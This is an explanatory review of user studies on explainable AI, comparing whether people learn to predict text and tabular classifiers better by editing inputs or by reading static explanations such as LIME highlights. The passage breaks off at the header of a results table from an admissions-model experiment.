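# Editing Inputs to Understand a Classifier: Interactive What-If Exploration Compared with Static Explanations

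## Predicting a model's behaviour, and two ways to learn it

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a review or a medical scan, to one of a fixed set of classes. The most accurate classifiers are often neural networks, which do too many calculations for anyone to follow. Researchers have proposed hundreds of methods for explaining their predictions. Far fewer researchers have tested whether these explanations help people understand the model better, or whether people would learn as much by trying a few inputs of their own.

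*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an angry hotel review. The writer spent a weekend there with family, found the staff rude and the room dusty, and warns others not to stay. A classifier trained to separate genuine hotel reviews from invented ones labels this one fake, with a model confidence of about 98%. (Model confidence is the probability the model gives to the class it predicts.) Two people could try to learn how this classifier works in different ways. One sees the review with the influential words highlighted, including "My" and "family", and may suspect that mentions of companions count towards fake. The other sees no highlights but can edit the review and see how the confidence changes. Changing "looked nice" to "were nice" in the sentence about the rooms lowers it by 1.3 points to 96.8%. This person may conclude that the wording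 mattered little and try deleting the mention of family next. Which of them will better predict what the model does with a review neither has seen?

The highlighted copy is a static explanation, meaning a fixed one that the person reading it cannot question or change. Its highlights come from a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the prediction. The person at the keyboard has query access, which is permission to submit inputs of their choice and see the outputs. Input editing means changing a given input and seeing the new output. What-if exploration, or probing for short, is a series of such queries made to learn how the model behaves.

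Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two tests of how well a person can predict a model. In forward simulation, the person predicts the model's output on a new input, even if they think that output is wrong. Someone who knows a review is genuine but expects the model to call it fake should answer "fake". In counterfactual simulation, the person already knows the output for one input and is asked about a changed version of it. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, the person works out what to change to get a different prediction. In Hase and Bansal (2020), *Evaluating Explainable AI*, the experimenters make the change and the person predicts the result, which is easier to run at scale than collecting free edits. Recent work such as Hong and Roth (2026), *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, uses "counterfactual simulation" in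 this later sense, as does the discussion here. The editing studies still use the original version, where the person makes the change, as the "manipulation" task. Researchers disagree about how much any of these tests reveals about understanding, but the answers can be marked right or wrong.

### Where the highlighted words come from

Word scores for a linear model take almost no extra computation. Each word in the vocabulary has one learned coefficient $w_j$. To classify a review, the model multiplies each coefficient by the word's value $x_j$ in that review (typically a count, scaled down for words that are common across reviews), adds the products to a constant $b$, and converts the sum $b + \sum_j w_j x_j$ into a probability. A word's score is either its coefficient or the product $w_j x_j$. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) notes that practitioners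 regularly inspect these products when they debug linear models. The scores involve no approximation, because the model computes its prediction from these same quantities. Because "family" has the same coefficient in every review, what a person learns about it from one review holds for the next.

A neural network has no such list of coefficients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, got round this with LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The program deletes words from the review at random, submits each mutilated copy to the classifier $f$, and records the probability that comes back. It then fits a small linear model $g$ to these records by minimising

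$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $z$ is a copy of the review with some words deleted, $z'$ lists which words remain, and $D$ is the copy's distance from the original review $x$, so that copies close to the original count for more. The small model is limited to a handful of words, and its coefficients for them are the scores. The scores describe the classifier's behaviour around that one review and are not guaranteed to hold for others. They also depend on which deletions the program happened to draw. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made LIME fairly robust to this sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) counts the sampling among the sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

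LIME is therefore also a what-if exploration, but a program makes the edits. A person who reads LIME's highlights and a person who edits the input draw on the same kind of evidence. The program makes many random deletions (5,000 samples in one of the timings that Ribeiro and colleagues report) and returns a few numbers. The human editor makes a few changes, chooses them for a reason, can replace words as well as delete them, and sees every result. Comparing the two methods is therefore partly a matter of comparing a summary of many experiments with direct experience of a few.

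Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, works from inside the network. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input number changes, and the obvious idea is to take it at the review in question. Their counterexample is a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only thing that could have produced the output of 1. The remedy is to start from a baseline $x'$ that carries no information (for text, a row of zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word), walk in a straight line to the real input, and add up the gradients along the way:

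$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the walk and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. The highlights marked "how many" as a sign of a numerical answer, as expected, but also showed the name "charles" pushing a question towards yes-or-no. They concede that the scores leave out interactions between inputs, which matter when predicting the effect of changing two words at once.

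### The test with fixed explanations

The later editing studies were a response to an experiment by Hase and Bansal. They tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some came back for a second test, making 39 tests in all. The experiment used two classifiers. One, a neural network, labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative and was right about 81% of the time. The other predicted from a table of personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

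Each test used one of five explanation methods. LIME showed five words with their weights. Anchor gave a set of words that, while present, will very probably keep the prediction the same. Decision Boundary changed the input step by step until the predicted class flipped, and showed the steps. Prototype showed a known case that the model treats as similar, along with the words that mattered to the similarity. Composite combined the other four methods.

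The forward test had four phases. Participants first studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's predictions, but no explanations. They then predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. Next they returned to the same 16 examples, now with explanations, and finally they predicted the same new inputs again. Hase and Bansal withheld explanations during both prediction phases because some, such as the LIME display, reveal the model's output. They also balanced the inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, so a participant who simply judged the reviews correctly would score 50%. They attribute any improvement between the two rounds to the explanations, although participants had also seen the examples a second time. That second look should raise scores if it has any effect, so it should not bias the test against explanations.

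The counterfactual test relied less on memory. Participants saw an input, its true label, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input, then predicted the model's output for the altered version. In a second round, they did the same while also seeing an explanation of the original prediction. Half of the alterations flipped the predicted class.

Hase and Bansal collected 1,103 forward and 1,063 counterfactual responses over the two kinds of data. The text results pool both tests and rest on 1,144 responses. Before they saw any explanations, participants predicted the text classifier correctly 62.7% of the time. With explanations their accuracy changed as follows:

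| Explanation | Responses | Change in accuracy (percentage points, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 190 | +1.0 ± 9.6 |
| Anchor | 181 | +1.7 ± 9.4 |
| Prototype | 223 | +3.7 ± 9.7 |
| Decision Boundary | 230 | −1.9 ± 13.3 |
| Composite | 320 | +3.8 ± 11.1 |

Every interval includes zero, but most also include a worthwhile gain of ten points. The experiment therefore did not show a benefit for text, but it was far from ruling one out. Hase and Bansal urge caution because the intervals are wide. They found clear gains for LIME on the tabular data (+11.3 ± 8.8) and for Prototype in the counterfactual tests when they pooled text and tables (+9.5 ± 8.6).

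One item shows how word scores can fail. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the prediction flipped to negative. LIME listed all three original words, but with weights below 0.04 against a starting value of 0.91, so a participant who relied on these weights would have expected no change. Only 7 of 13 responses made after seeing an explanation were correct. On another item, the weights supported the correct answer, and correct answers among participants who saw LIME or Prototype explanations rose from 3 of 6 to 5 of 6.

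Participants also seemed unable to tell the useful explanations from the useless ones. They rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction on a seven-point scale. LIME had the highest average rating for text, 4.8, although it improved accuracy by only one point. In the counterfactual test on text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

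Some participants complained that, by the time they had to predict, they struggled to remember what they had learned from the examples. This is a serious problem for the forward test, because an explanation might teach participants something real about the model without improving their scores if they forget it before the test, and they had no notes to consult. Participants also could not check a tentative idea about the model, for instance by typing in "teary" and seeing what happened. Arora and colleagues addressed both problems by mixing the test items in with the training items and giving participants query access.

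Work since 2020 has not overturned the earlier findings on fixed explanations. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 user studies and found that explanations fairly reliably make people feel they understand a model but have mixed effects on tests of whether they do. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) still calls the evidence mixed: some formats improved people's predictions, while others made no difference or were associated with worse ones. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, used language models instead of human participants and had them learn to predict the outputs of text classifiers. For three of the four language models, explanations (including LIME) brought only small gains over the same examples without explanations; for the fourth, the pattern reversed. These language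 models were of modest size, and people may learn differently.

### Three comparisons that look alike

The survey by Rong and colleagues also finds that interactivity tends to improve understanding, trust and usability. But "interaction helps" can mean at least three things, depending on which groups the experimenters compare, so the finding doesn't necessarily favour people who edit the inputs themselves.

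Researchers can compare people who probe the model with people who read a static explanation, as in the example of the two hotel-review readers. They can let everyone probe and give explanations to only some, which measures what explanations add to probing. Or they can compare either aid alone with a control group that sees examples of the model's outputs but gets no explanation and cannot edit inputs. Rong and colleagues insist on a baseline without explanations because a study that only compares explanation methods with one another can show which is best, but not whether any of them is better than no explanation.

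The measured benefit of an aid can depend heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose people predict the model correctly 60% of the time with no aid, 70% with highlights, 70% with editing, and 70% with both, because people learn the same thing from highlights and edits. An experiment that adds highlights to editing would show no benefit from highlights, and one that compares editing with highlights would show a tie. Compared with no aid, either one alone improves accuracy by ten percentage points. All of these results would be correct, but someone who had read only the first experiment might well conclude that highlights are useless.

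A no-explanation control group gets the same task and model outputs as the other groups but no explanation, so what it is a control for depends on the task. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, the control group studies fixed examples, so the comparison is between static explanation and nothing. In the hotel-review study, Arora and colleagues let the control group edit freely, so they compare probing with explanation against probing alone, and they have no group that only reads highlights. The two experiments' null results for LIME are therefore answers to different questions, which is easy to miss because both control groups go by the same name. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) comes closest to covering all three comparisons in a single design. It crosses three formats (no explanation, a heatmap over the words, a bar chart) with the presence or absence of a box where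 people can type their own text, which gives six groups.

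## The hotel-review experiment: editing text with and without explanations

In an experiment presented at the 2022 AAAI conference, Arora and colleagues had 173 participants edit hotel reviews. After each change, all participants saw how confident a classifier was that the review was fake or genuine, but only some groups also saw explanations. Researchers who favour letting people probe a model and researchers who favour explanations both cite the results.

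### Why fake hotel reviews

Arora and colleagues chose a task that people do badly and models do well, so that participants' scores would better reflect what they had learned about the classifier. If it had sorted film reviews into positive and negative, participants could have predicted most of its answers by judging each review themselves.

Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) had built a dataset for this task in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*. They hired 400 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each a dollar to write one fake review. The writers had to imagine that they worked in a hotel's marketing department and their boss wanted a realistic, flattering review to post online. For the genuine half, Ott and colleagues took 400 five-star reviews of the same 20 Chicago hotels from TripAdvisor. They excluded first-time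 reviewers, whose posts are more likely to be spam, and matched review lengths across the two halves.

Three student volunteers then judged 160 of these reviews. They were right 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1% of the time, and only the best did reliably better than chance. All three judged too many reviews genuine, and one called fewer than 12% fake although half were. Classifiers that used only the words in the reviews got nearly 90% right.

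Most people would not think of the words that distinguished the fake reviews from the genuine ones. In a linear model that Ott and colleagues trained, "my", "husband", "luxury", "vacation" and "chicago" counted towards fake, while "location", "floor", "bathroom" and "small" counted towards genuine. They suggest that people who have never been in the room find it hard to describe its layout, so they write about their companions and the occasion instead. Even a reader who knew the research on lying could be misled, because earlier studies had found that liars say "I" less often, but these fake reviewers said it more, perhaps to make their presence at the hotel more convincing.

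Arora and colleagues cite Ott and colleagues for a human accuracy of about 60%. But Ott and colleagues describe 800 positive reviews, while Arora and colleagues count 1,600 reviews in their dataset, and the example on their screen is an angry one. They evidently used a later version enlarged with negative reviews, so the human figure covers only part of their material. They also argue that participants would have no preconceptions about a task that people do so badly. That seems too strong, since the three volunteers did badly partly because of a preconception that most reviews are genuine.

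Each participant used one of two classifiers. One was a logistic regression, a linear model, which was right 87.8% of the time. The other, BERT, is far more complex. It is a neural network that Google pretrained on a large body of text, and after Arora and colleagues trained it further on the hotel reviews, it was right 89.8% of the time.

### What a participant did

A participant reads the angry review of the weekend trip and clicks "genuine" or "fake" to guess the model's prediction, with only one try. The screen then shows that the model predicted "fake", along with its confidence and, in the groups with explanations, the highlights.

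Below this is a box with a copy of the review, and the participant's task is to edit the copy until the model predicts "genuine". The program recalculates the prediction, the confidence and the highlights three seconds after the last change, or immediately if the participant presses a key combination. The screen also shows how much the last attempt and the best attempt so far have each lowered the confidence. Editing ends when the predicted class changes or after three minutes.

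Participants received a test review after every two of these training reviews. They again made a guess and then had up to three minutes to edit the review, but this time without explanations. They could still see the prediction and confidence change as they typed, so a participant who remembered nothing from training could find a successful edit by trial and error. The test therefore measures how much the earlier explanations help someone who can still experiment with edits, rather than knowledge alone.

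Each participant worked through 20 training and 10 test reviews in a session of about 90 minutes. On average, participants made 7.5 edits per review and so saw the model's output for about 225 different texts.

Arora and colleagues restricted the edits, because otherwise participants could most easily change the prediction by writing a different review. The edited version had to describe the same experience of the hotel. Participants could rephrase the review and remove or change details unrelated to the quality of the stay, for example by turning "My husband and I" into "We", but they could not invent a complaint about unfriendly staff. A review edited under these rules that flips the prediction is an adversarial example, an input changed to mislead the model while keeping much the same meaning for a human reader.

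To enforce the rules, Arora and colleagues first automatically discarded submissions if half of the original words were gone or if the number of word changes exceeded 90% of the review's length. These limits would let through a nearly complete rewrite, so the researchers relied mainly on reading the remaining edits themselves and rejecting those that changed the story.

### The seven groups

Arora and colleagues assigned participants at random to seven groups of 25, and later disqualified two people in one group for breaking the rules. Two groups worked with the logistic regression. One saw no explanation, and the other saw words highlighted according to the model's own coefficients. The remaining five groups worked with BERT and saw one of the following in training:

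- no explanation
- highlights from LIME
- highlights from integrated gradients
- highlights from a linear "student" model that imitates BERT
- the student's highlights together with its global cue words, a list of the words that most strongly push the model towards each class across all inputs

The participants were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States with a good record on earlier jobs. They first had to pass a trial with two reviews and no explanations. Arora and colleagues rejected people who guessed within five seconds (too fast to have read the review), skipped the editing, or made edits that were ungrammatical or changed the story. The main study paid $20, plus 10 cents for each correct guess and 20 cents for each flipped prediction.

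Everyone trained on the same 20 reviews. The test reviews varied between five cohorts, to which participants were also assigned at random, so that the results would not depend on a handful of texts. To separate the effect of an explanation from the difficulty of a cohort's reviews, Arora and colleagues fitted a regression:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{treatment}}\,x_{\text{treatment}} + \alpha_{\text{cohort}}\,x_{\text{cohort}}$$

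Here $y$ is the outcome, the two $x$ terms record which group and cohort a participant was in, and $\beta_0$ is the level of the control group. $\alpha_{\text{cohort}}$ accounts for differences between cohorts, and $\beta_{\text{treatment}}$ is the number of points by which an explanation raised or lowered the outcome compared with the no-explanation control for the same model.

They fitted this regression to three outcomes. The first was the accuracy of the guesses, a form of forward simulation. The second was the flip rate, the share of reviews whose predicted class participants changed by editing. The third was the confidence reduction, the number of percentage points by which the edits lowered the model's confidence in its original prediction. Arora and colleagues expected the editing measures to pick up partial knowledge. A participant might know that "my" counts towards fake, and use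 that, without knowing how all the words in a review combine to produce a prediction.

### How BERT got a linear student

LIME fits a separate linear model to BERT's behaviour around each review. Arora and colleagues also fitted a single linear model to BERT's behaviour on thousands of reviews.

Arora and colleagues downloaded another 13,700 hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, ran BERT on all of them and recorded whether it labelled each one fake or genuine. They then trained a linear model, the student, to predict these labels from the words in the review. They didn't need to know which reviews really were fake, because the student was trained to reproduce BERT's answers, including the wrong ones. Since the student has one coefficient for each word, they could sort its vocabulary and take the 20 words that counted most towards fake and the 20 that counted most towards genuine. These 40 words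 are the global cue words. The student's coefficients also supplied the highlights.

The student agreed with BERT on 88.2% of the downloaded reviews, but this figure may overstate how well it copies BERT. The student was trained on BERT's labels for these same reviews. Most TripAdvisor reviews are also presumably genuine, and if BERT labelled most of them that way, a student could often agree with it by always answering "genuine". Arora and colleagues do not report how many reviews BERT gave each label. In any case, the highlights and cue words describe the student exactly and BERT only approximately.

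Unlike any kind of highlighting, the lists show someone trying to flip a prediction which words to add as well as which to remove. Highlights can only mark words already in the review. If the student's list for genuine reviews contained words like "location" and "floor", as the list from Ott and colleagues did, a participant could add them to a sentence without changing the review's verdict on the hotel.

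### Results

The table shows the averages for all seven groups, with 95% intervals in brackets. Guesses and flips are in percent, and confidence is in percentage points. Explanations were on screen for the "training" reviews but not for the "test" reviews. The control groups saw no explanations in either set.

| Model and explanation | Correct guesses | Flip rate, training | Confidence reduction, training | Flip rate, test | Confidence reduction, test |
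|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, none | 54.5 [51.0, 58.0] | 8.2 [5.4, 11.6] | 8.0 [7.0, 9.0] | 15.0 [10.8, 19.4] | 5.9 [4.3, 7.8] |
| Logistic regression, own coefficients | 53.1 [50.0, 57.0] | 36.7 [24.8, 49.3] | 21.3 [19.5, 23.1] | 16.0 [10.8, 21.6] | 8.9 [7.2, 10.6] |
| BERT, none | 57.1 [54.0, 61.0] | about 15 [11.6, 18.8] | 10.7 [8.6, 12.8] | 12.4 [7.6, 18.1] | 9.2 [6.6, 11.9] |
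| BERT, LIME | 56.4 [53.0, 60.0] | 14.4 [10.5, 19.5] | 10.2 [8.2, 12.3] | 7.7 [4.4, 11.3] | 6.1 [4.1, 8.2] |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6 [54.0, 60.0] | 23.6 [19.4, 28.0] | 16.5 [14.0, 19.2] | 13.6 [8.2, 19.3] | 10.4 [7.7, 13.3] |
| BERT, student's highlights | 60.5 [57.0, 64.0] | 32.2 [27.1, 37.3] | 22.6 [19.7, 25.6] | 21.3 [15.7, 27.4] | 14.9 [11.6, 18.4] |
| BERT, student's highlights and cue words | 55.7 [51.0, 60.0] | 40.6 [32.0, 49.6] | 29.9 [26.8, 33.0] | 31.6 [23.2, 40.8] | 23.6 [19.7, 27.6] |

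The fair comparisons are within a column, between groups that worked with the same model. Comparing training with test is riskier because the reviews differ. In the logistic regression's control group, the flip rate nearly doubled from training to test while the confidence reduction fell, probably because the model had low initial confidence on more of the test reviews, and a small edit is enough to flip such predictions.

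The regression gives the following differences from the control group for the same model, again with 95% intervals:

| Model and explanation | Correct guesses | Flip rate, test | Confidence reduction, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, own coefficients | +2.3 [−2.1, 6.7] | +2.6 [−3.2, 8.4] | +2.9 [−0.2, 6.0] |
| BERT, LIME | −0.0 [−5.5, 5.4] | −4.4 [−12.5, 3.7] | −2.9 [−8.6, 2.8] |
| BERT, integrated gradients | −1.2 [−9.9, 3.1] | +1.2 [−6.7, 9.1] | +1.0 [−4.6, 6.6] |
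| BERT, student's highlights | +3.4 [−2.0, 8.8] | +7.3 [−0.8, 15.4] | +5.0 [−0.7, 10.7] |
| BERT, student's highlights and cue words | −1.7 [−6.9, 3.6] | +18.7 [10.8, 26.6] | +14.3 [8.7, 19.9] |

No explanation reliably helped participants guess the model's label. Their accuracy was so low that they may not have used any knowledge of the model. A person who ignores the model and judges only whether each review is fake will usually be right about 60% of the time. BERT is right 89.8% of the time, so if their errors are independent, the person and BERT will agree on 0.6 × 0.898 + 0.4 × 0.102, or about 58%, of the reviews. The control group for BERT guessed its label correctly 57.1% of the time.

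The guessing scores have a weakness as a measure of learning. Participants guessed before they saw each explanation, in both training and the test, so Arora and colleagues averaged all 30 guesses. That average includes the first few guesses, which participants made when they had seen almost nothing of the model, and these would dilute any later improvement.

**Editing the logistic regression.** While the model's coefficients were highlighted on screen, participants flipped its prediction on 36.7% of the training reviews, against 8.2% in the control group. Once the highlights were gone, the two groups' flip rates were nearly the same, at 16.0% and 15.0%. This is surprising because a linear model's coefficients are exact and stay the same from one review to the next. Participants evidently used the highlights to edit the current review but learned little that helped them edit later ones.

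Whether participants learned anything depends on the confidence reduction, which Arora and colleagues report inconsistently. In the text, they report a gain at test of 3.0 points, significant at the 0.05 level. In their table of regression results, the gain is 2.9 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.0, and they mark it as significant only at the 0.1 level. The interval includes zero, so it supports only the weaker claim. The abstract presents this gain as one of the main findings, but it is better read as weak evidence of a small effect.

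Another oddity is that the group with coefficients guessed slightly worse than its control on average (53.1% against 54.5%), but the regression shows it 2.3 points ahead. For integrated gradients, the interval around the guessing result is lopsided, which suggests a misprint. Neither problem changes the conclusion about guessing, since all the intervals include zero.

**Editing BERT.** LIME made no difference in training. At test, the LIME group flipped 7.7% of reviews and the control group flipped 12.4%, but the interval around this difference is too wide to conclude that LIME did harm. Integrated gradients raised the flip rate by 8.8 percentage points in training, but the advantage disappeared at test, as it had with the logistic regression coefficients.

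The student's highlights look better, with participants flipping 21.3% of test reviews. But the intervals for both editing measures include zero, and Arora and colleagues mark both gains as significant only at the 0.1 level, although they write more confidently in the text that these highlights help at test. Adding the cue words produced the clear gain. Participants in that group flipped 31.6% of the test reviews, or about three of their ten, compared with about one in the control group, and they did so without the lists in front of them.

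Arora and colleagues call the group with only the student's highlights an ablation, meaning a condition that removes one ingredient, here the lists, to isolate its effect. They do not report a direct test between the two student groups, but the effect of the lists can be roughly estimated. The groups are about the same size, so the margin of error should be close to that of the comparisons with the control, about eight points for flips. The gap between the groups is 11.4 points (18.7 − 7.3), so the lists probably did help, though editors who had seen them still failed to flip two thirds of the test reviews.

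Even this group guessed no better than the control group. Apparently, a person can know a few words that change BERT's confidence and still be unable to predict how it will classify a whole review.

### Where people edited, and whether it worked

An explanation might show no effect because participants ignored it. To check this, Arora and colleagues used the program's record of every edit to count how often participants edited the top 20% of words in each review, ranked by highlight score. If participants edited at random, about 20% of edits would fall on these words.

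| Explanation | First deletion | First substitution | All deletions | All substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression's coefficients | 48.5% | 43.0% | 40.4% | 41.8% |
| LIME | 56.8% | 67.2% | 39.2% | 49.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 48.1% | 50.8% | 32.4% | 45.9% |
| Student's highlights | 42.5% | 47.1% | 33.9% | 42.4% |

All of these figures are well above the 20% expected by chance, and Arora and colleagues conclude that participants responded to the highlights. They are probably right, but chance is a weak baseline because people don't edit reviews at random. Participants may choose "luxury" or "husband" before "the" or "of" without any prompting, and the rules against changing the story make some words easier to edit than others. A better baseline would come from scoring the control group's reviews with the same methods, keeping the scores hidden, and counting how often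 participants edit the top words anyway. Arora and colleagues do not report this. The drop from first edits to all edits is consistent with their conclusion, since it suggests that participants tried the highlighted words first and then looked elsewhere.

They also measured how much each edit contributed to the fall in confidence. Edits to highlighted words lowered confidence more than edits to other words, but how much more depended on the method. Words highlighted by integrated gradients or by the student contributed more than words highlighted by LIME. Participants followed LIME most readily, making two thirds of their first substitutions on words it highlighted, so inattention does not explain their lack of success with it.

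Arora and colleagues counted how many insertions and deletions involved a cue word from the lists. In training, 17.1% of insertions and 21.2% of deletions did. At test, with the lists hidden, the figures were 18.2% and 23.7%, so participants kept using these words from memory at about the same rate. Participants would have deleted some of these words anyway, as with the highlights, but that explains the insertions less well, because participants could have typed almost any word. The lists were also easier to remember than the highlights, since participants saw the same 40 words with every training review, while the highlights changed with each review.

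### What the groups can be used to compare

All seven groups could query the classifier during both training and testing, so the differences between them measure what explanations add to probing. They don't show whether probing teaches more than a static explanation, or whether it taught the control groups anything. Showing that it did would require a comparison group that skipped the training, or studied fixed examples in it, and then took the same test.

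The program recalculated the highlights after every edit, so they were not static explanations. A participant who deleted "family" could see how the scores of the remaining words changed. These should have been favourable conditions for highlights, because people could probe them by editing as well as read them, yet Arora and colleagues found that LIME and integrated gradients left no measurable benefit at test. The list of cue words worked best, and it was the only aid that stayed the same whatever the participant typed. This does not show that static explanations work better than probing, because the people who used the list were probing too. They could read that "location" counts towards genuine, type it into a review and see at once whether it worked there.

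The groups may also have probed the model by different amounts. Editing stopped as soon as the prediction flipped, so participants with useful highlights finished many training reviews early. They may have made fewer edits and seen fewer of the model's outputs than control participants, who more often had to keep trying until the three minutes ran out. Arora and colleagues report the average of 7.5 edits over all participants, not for each group. If control participants did get more practice, the comparison at test understates what the explanations taught, because the participants who saw explanations had probed less. This could partly explain why the logistic regression coefficients helped so much in training and so little afterwards.

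Arora and colleagues call their negative result on guessing stronger than earlier ones, because their participants had more access to the model and because explanations failed even for a linear model. The point about the linear model is fair. But more access could also make explanations less useful, since participants may learn from their own edits what the highlights would have shown them.

Results from an earlier study cannot stand in for the missing group. Hase and Bansal tested static explanations, but they used single sentences from film reviews, a different neural network, and trained undergraduates who took the test in person and served as their own controls. They also chose the inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, while the models in the hotel-review study were wrong on about one in ten. Any of these differences could change the scores more than query access does. The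 scores also measure different tasks. Hase and Bansal's participants scored 62.7% before seeing any explanation, compared with 57.1% for the people who probed BERT without explanations, but the 62.7% includes counterfactual tests, in which participants already knew the model's prediction for the original text.

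## The view that free probing explains a model better than a fixed display

The hotel-review study did not settle whether people learn more by probing a model or by reading about it. Researchers in human–computer interaction have compared the two directly, though with tables of personal details instead of text. They had reasons to expect people to learn more by probing.

### The case for letting people ask

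Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, start from the psychological finding that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "indigo bunting", a blue bird. Someone who expected another bird, such as a chickadee, needs to hear about the colour, while someone who wonders why the model didn't see denim pants needs to hear about the wings and beak. A designer who fixes the explanation in advance has to guess which alternative the person has in mind. This part of the argument is weaker for hotel reviews, where the only alternative to "fake" is "genuine", but two readers of the same review can still wonder about different words in it.

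Weld and Bansal's other reason is that any readable explanation of a large neural network leaves things out, and the reader can't tell from the explanation whether the missing parts matter. They propose letting people keep asking questions until they are satisfied. A person might ask for more detail, ask which training examples most influenced the prediction, or change the input and resubmit it.

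Weld and Bansal illustrate this with an imagined exchange about a classifier that tells dogs from fish. It correctly labels a picture as a fish, and the user asks for a LIME explanation. The highlights make the user worry that the model is relying on the background. The user asks to see the most influential training images, which also contain sea anemones, although the model seems to recognise the clownfish too. The user then removes the background from the picture and submits it again. If the model still predicts "fish", the original prediction did not depend on the background. A fixed display could have included this test only if its designer had foreseen the worry. But the worry came from a LIME explanation, so Weld and Bansal are arguing for probing in addition to explanations, not as a replacement for them.

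Weld and Bansal also suggest that a model is intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how changing a feature will change the output. This test is close to counterfactual simulation, and someone who edits inputs is practising the skill it tests. For a linear model of text, Weld and Bansal think the word weights are enough, since a reader can tell from a weight's sign and size what would happen if the word were missing. The hotel-review experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since seeing such weights in training did little to improve participants' edits at test.

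Ferguson, Batra and colleagues (2021) reached a similar view in *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium*, after three and a half years in a US Defense Department research programme. They worked mostly on systems that answer questions about pictures, and found that simple static explanations only slightly helped people predict whether a system would get a particular question right. They concluded that explanations become considerably more useful when people can edit or explore them.

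In one of their experiments, the team explored a system's answers with an interactive browser and wrote down what they had learned as a short set of rules. For example, the system was almost always right if the answer was a sport, an animal or a location, and almost always wrong if it had to read letters or numbers. About 200 people predicted whether the system would answer correctly with these rules on screen, and about 200 others did so without them. The rules raised the accuracy of these predictions from 61.4% to 63.9%. The gain was small, so people who explore a system may find it hard to pass on what they learn in a fixed text. But the experiment doesn't show that exploring teaches more, because the team didn't test people who had used the browser themselves.

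Probing also lets people use knowledge that an algorithm lacks. A program that searches for the smallest change that would flip a decision needs rules to stop it from proposing absurd changes. In *An Interactive Interface for Feature Space Navigation*, Cappuccio and colleagues instead let users change a person's details freely and relied on their common sense to keep the changes realistic. If the first attempt doesn't work well, the user can try another. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) describes a similar option for images. Its 24 participants, who varied in their knowledge of machine learning and of birds, could edit a picture to see how the explanation changed, filter the explanations, and overlay labels on them. Together, these tools eased some of the problems of static displays, partly because they let people explore the model beyond their immediate task.

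The What-If Tool lets a user change a value in a record, such as a person's capital gains, and see the new prediction. The Language Interpretability Tool lets a user edit a sentence and compare the model's outputs. *PRAXA* (Gathani, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 134 papers on what-if systems from visualisation and human–computer interaction venues and found that only 9% dealt with text, while 68% dealt with data that has several variables per record. It also found that most systems support only single-step analyses, although users need to reason in several steps.

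### The admissions experiment

The most direct evidence for probing comes from Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*. They took up Weld and Bansal's proposal and an earlier review's complaint that most explanations are static and assume a single message to convey. Their linear model used 15 attributes, including test scores and grades, to sort applicants to a master's programme into four classes: strong reject, weak reject, weak accept and strong accept. To train it, they invented 100 applicants who matched the published statistics of a public university, and two of the researchers labelled each one by hand.

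Cheng and colleagues worked out the designs in two workshops with students, interface designers and a member of an admissions committee. They then built four versions, two interactive ones in which participants could change an applicant's attributes and see the model's new decision, and two static ones in which they scrolled through a fixed set of applicants and decisions. One interactive version and one static version also showed the model's inner workings as a bar chart in which the weighted attributes added up to the decision.

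Cheng and colleagues recruited 202 people on Mechanical Turk and dropped three who failed an attention check, leaving 199. About 70% of these knew little or nothing about algorithms. They were randomly assigned to one of the four versions or to a control group, which saw only a list of the attributes. This control is weaker than those in the earlier experiments because its members never saw a decision by the model. The group closest to a usual no-explanation control is the static group with hidden workings, which saw 20 applicants and the model's decision on each.

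The quiz had 12 questions of three kinds:

- Three questions asked about unnamed attributes. Most people would guess that better grades help an applicant, whether or not they have learned anything about the model. Cheng and colleagues therefore hid the names of some attributes and asked, for instance, what raising "Unnamed Attribute 1" from 40 to 70 would do to an applicant's chances.
- Four questions asked which of several changes would help an applicant most, such as 15 more points on the verbal or on the quantitative part of an entrance exam.
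- Five questions asked for the model's decision on an applicant, or which of three applicants had the best chance.

The table gives each group's average results. Each score or time is the control group's average plus the group's estimated gain. The 95% intervals come from the standard errors that Cheng and colleagues report.

| Group | Score out of 12 | Gain over control | Felt understanding (1 to 7) | Minutes |
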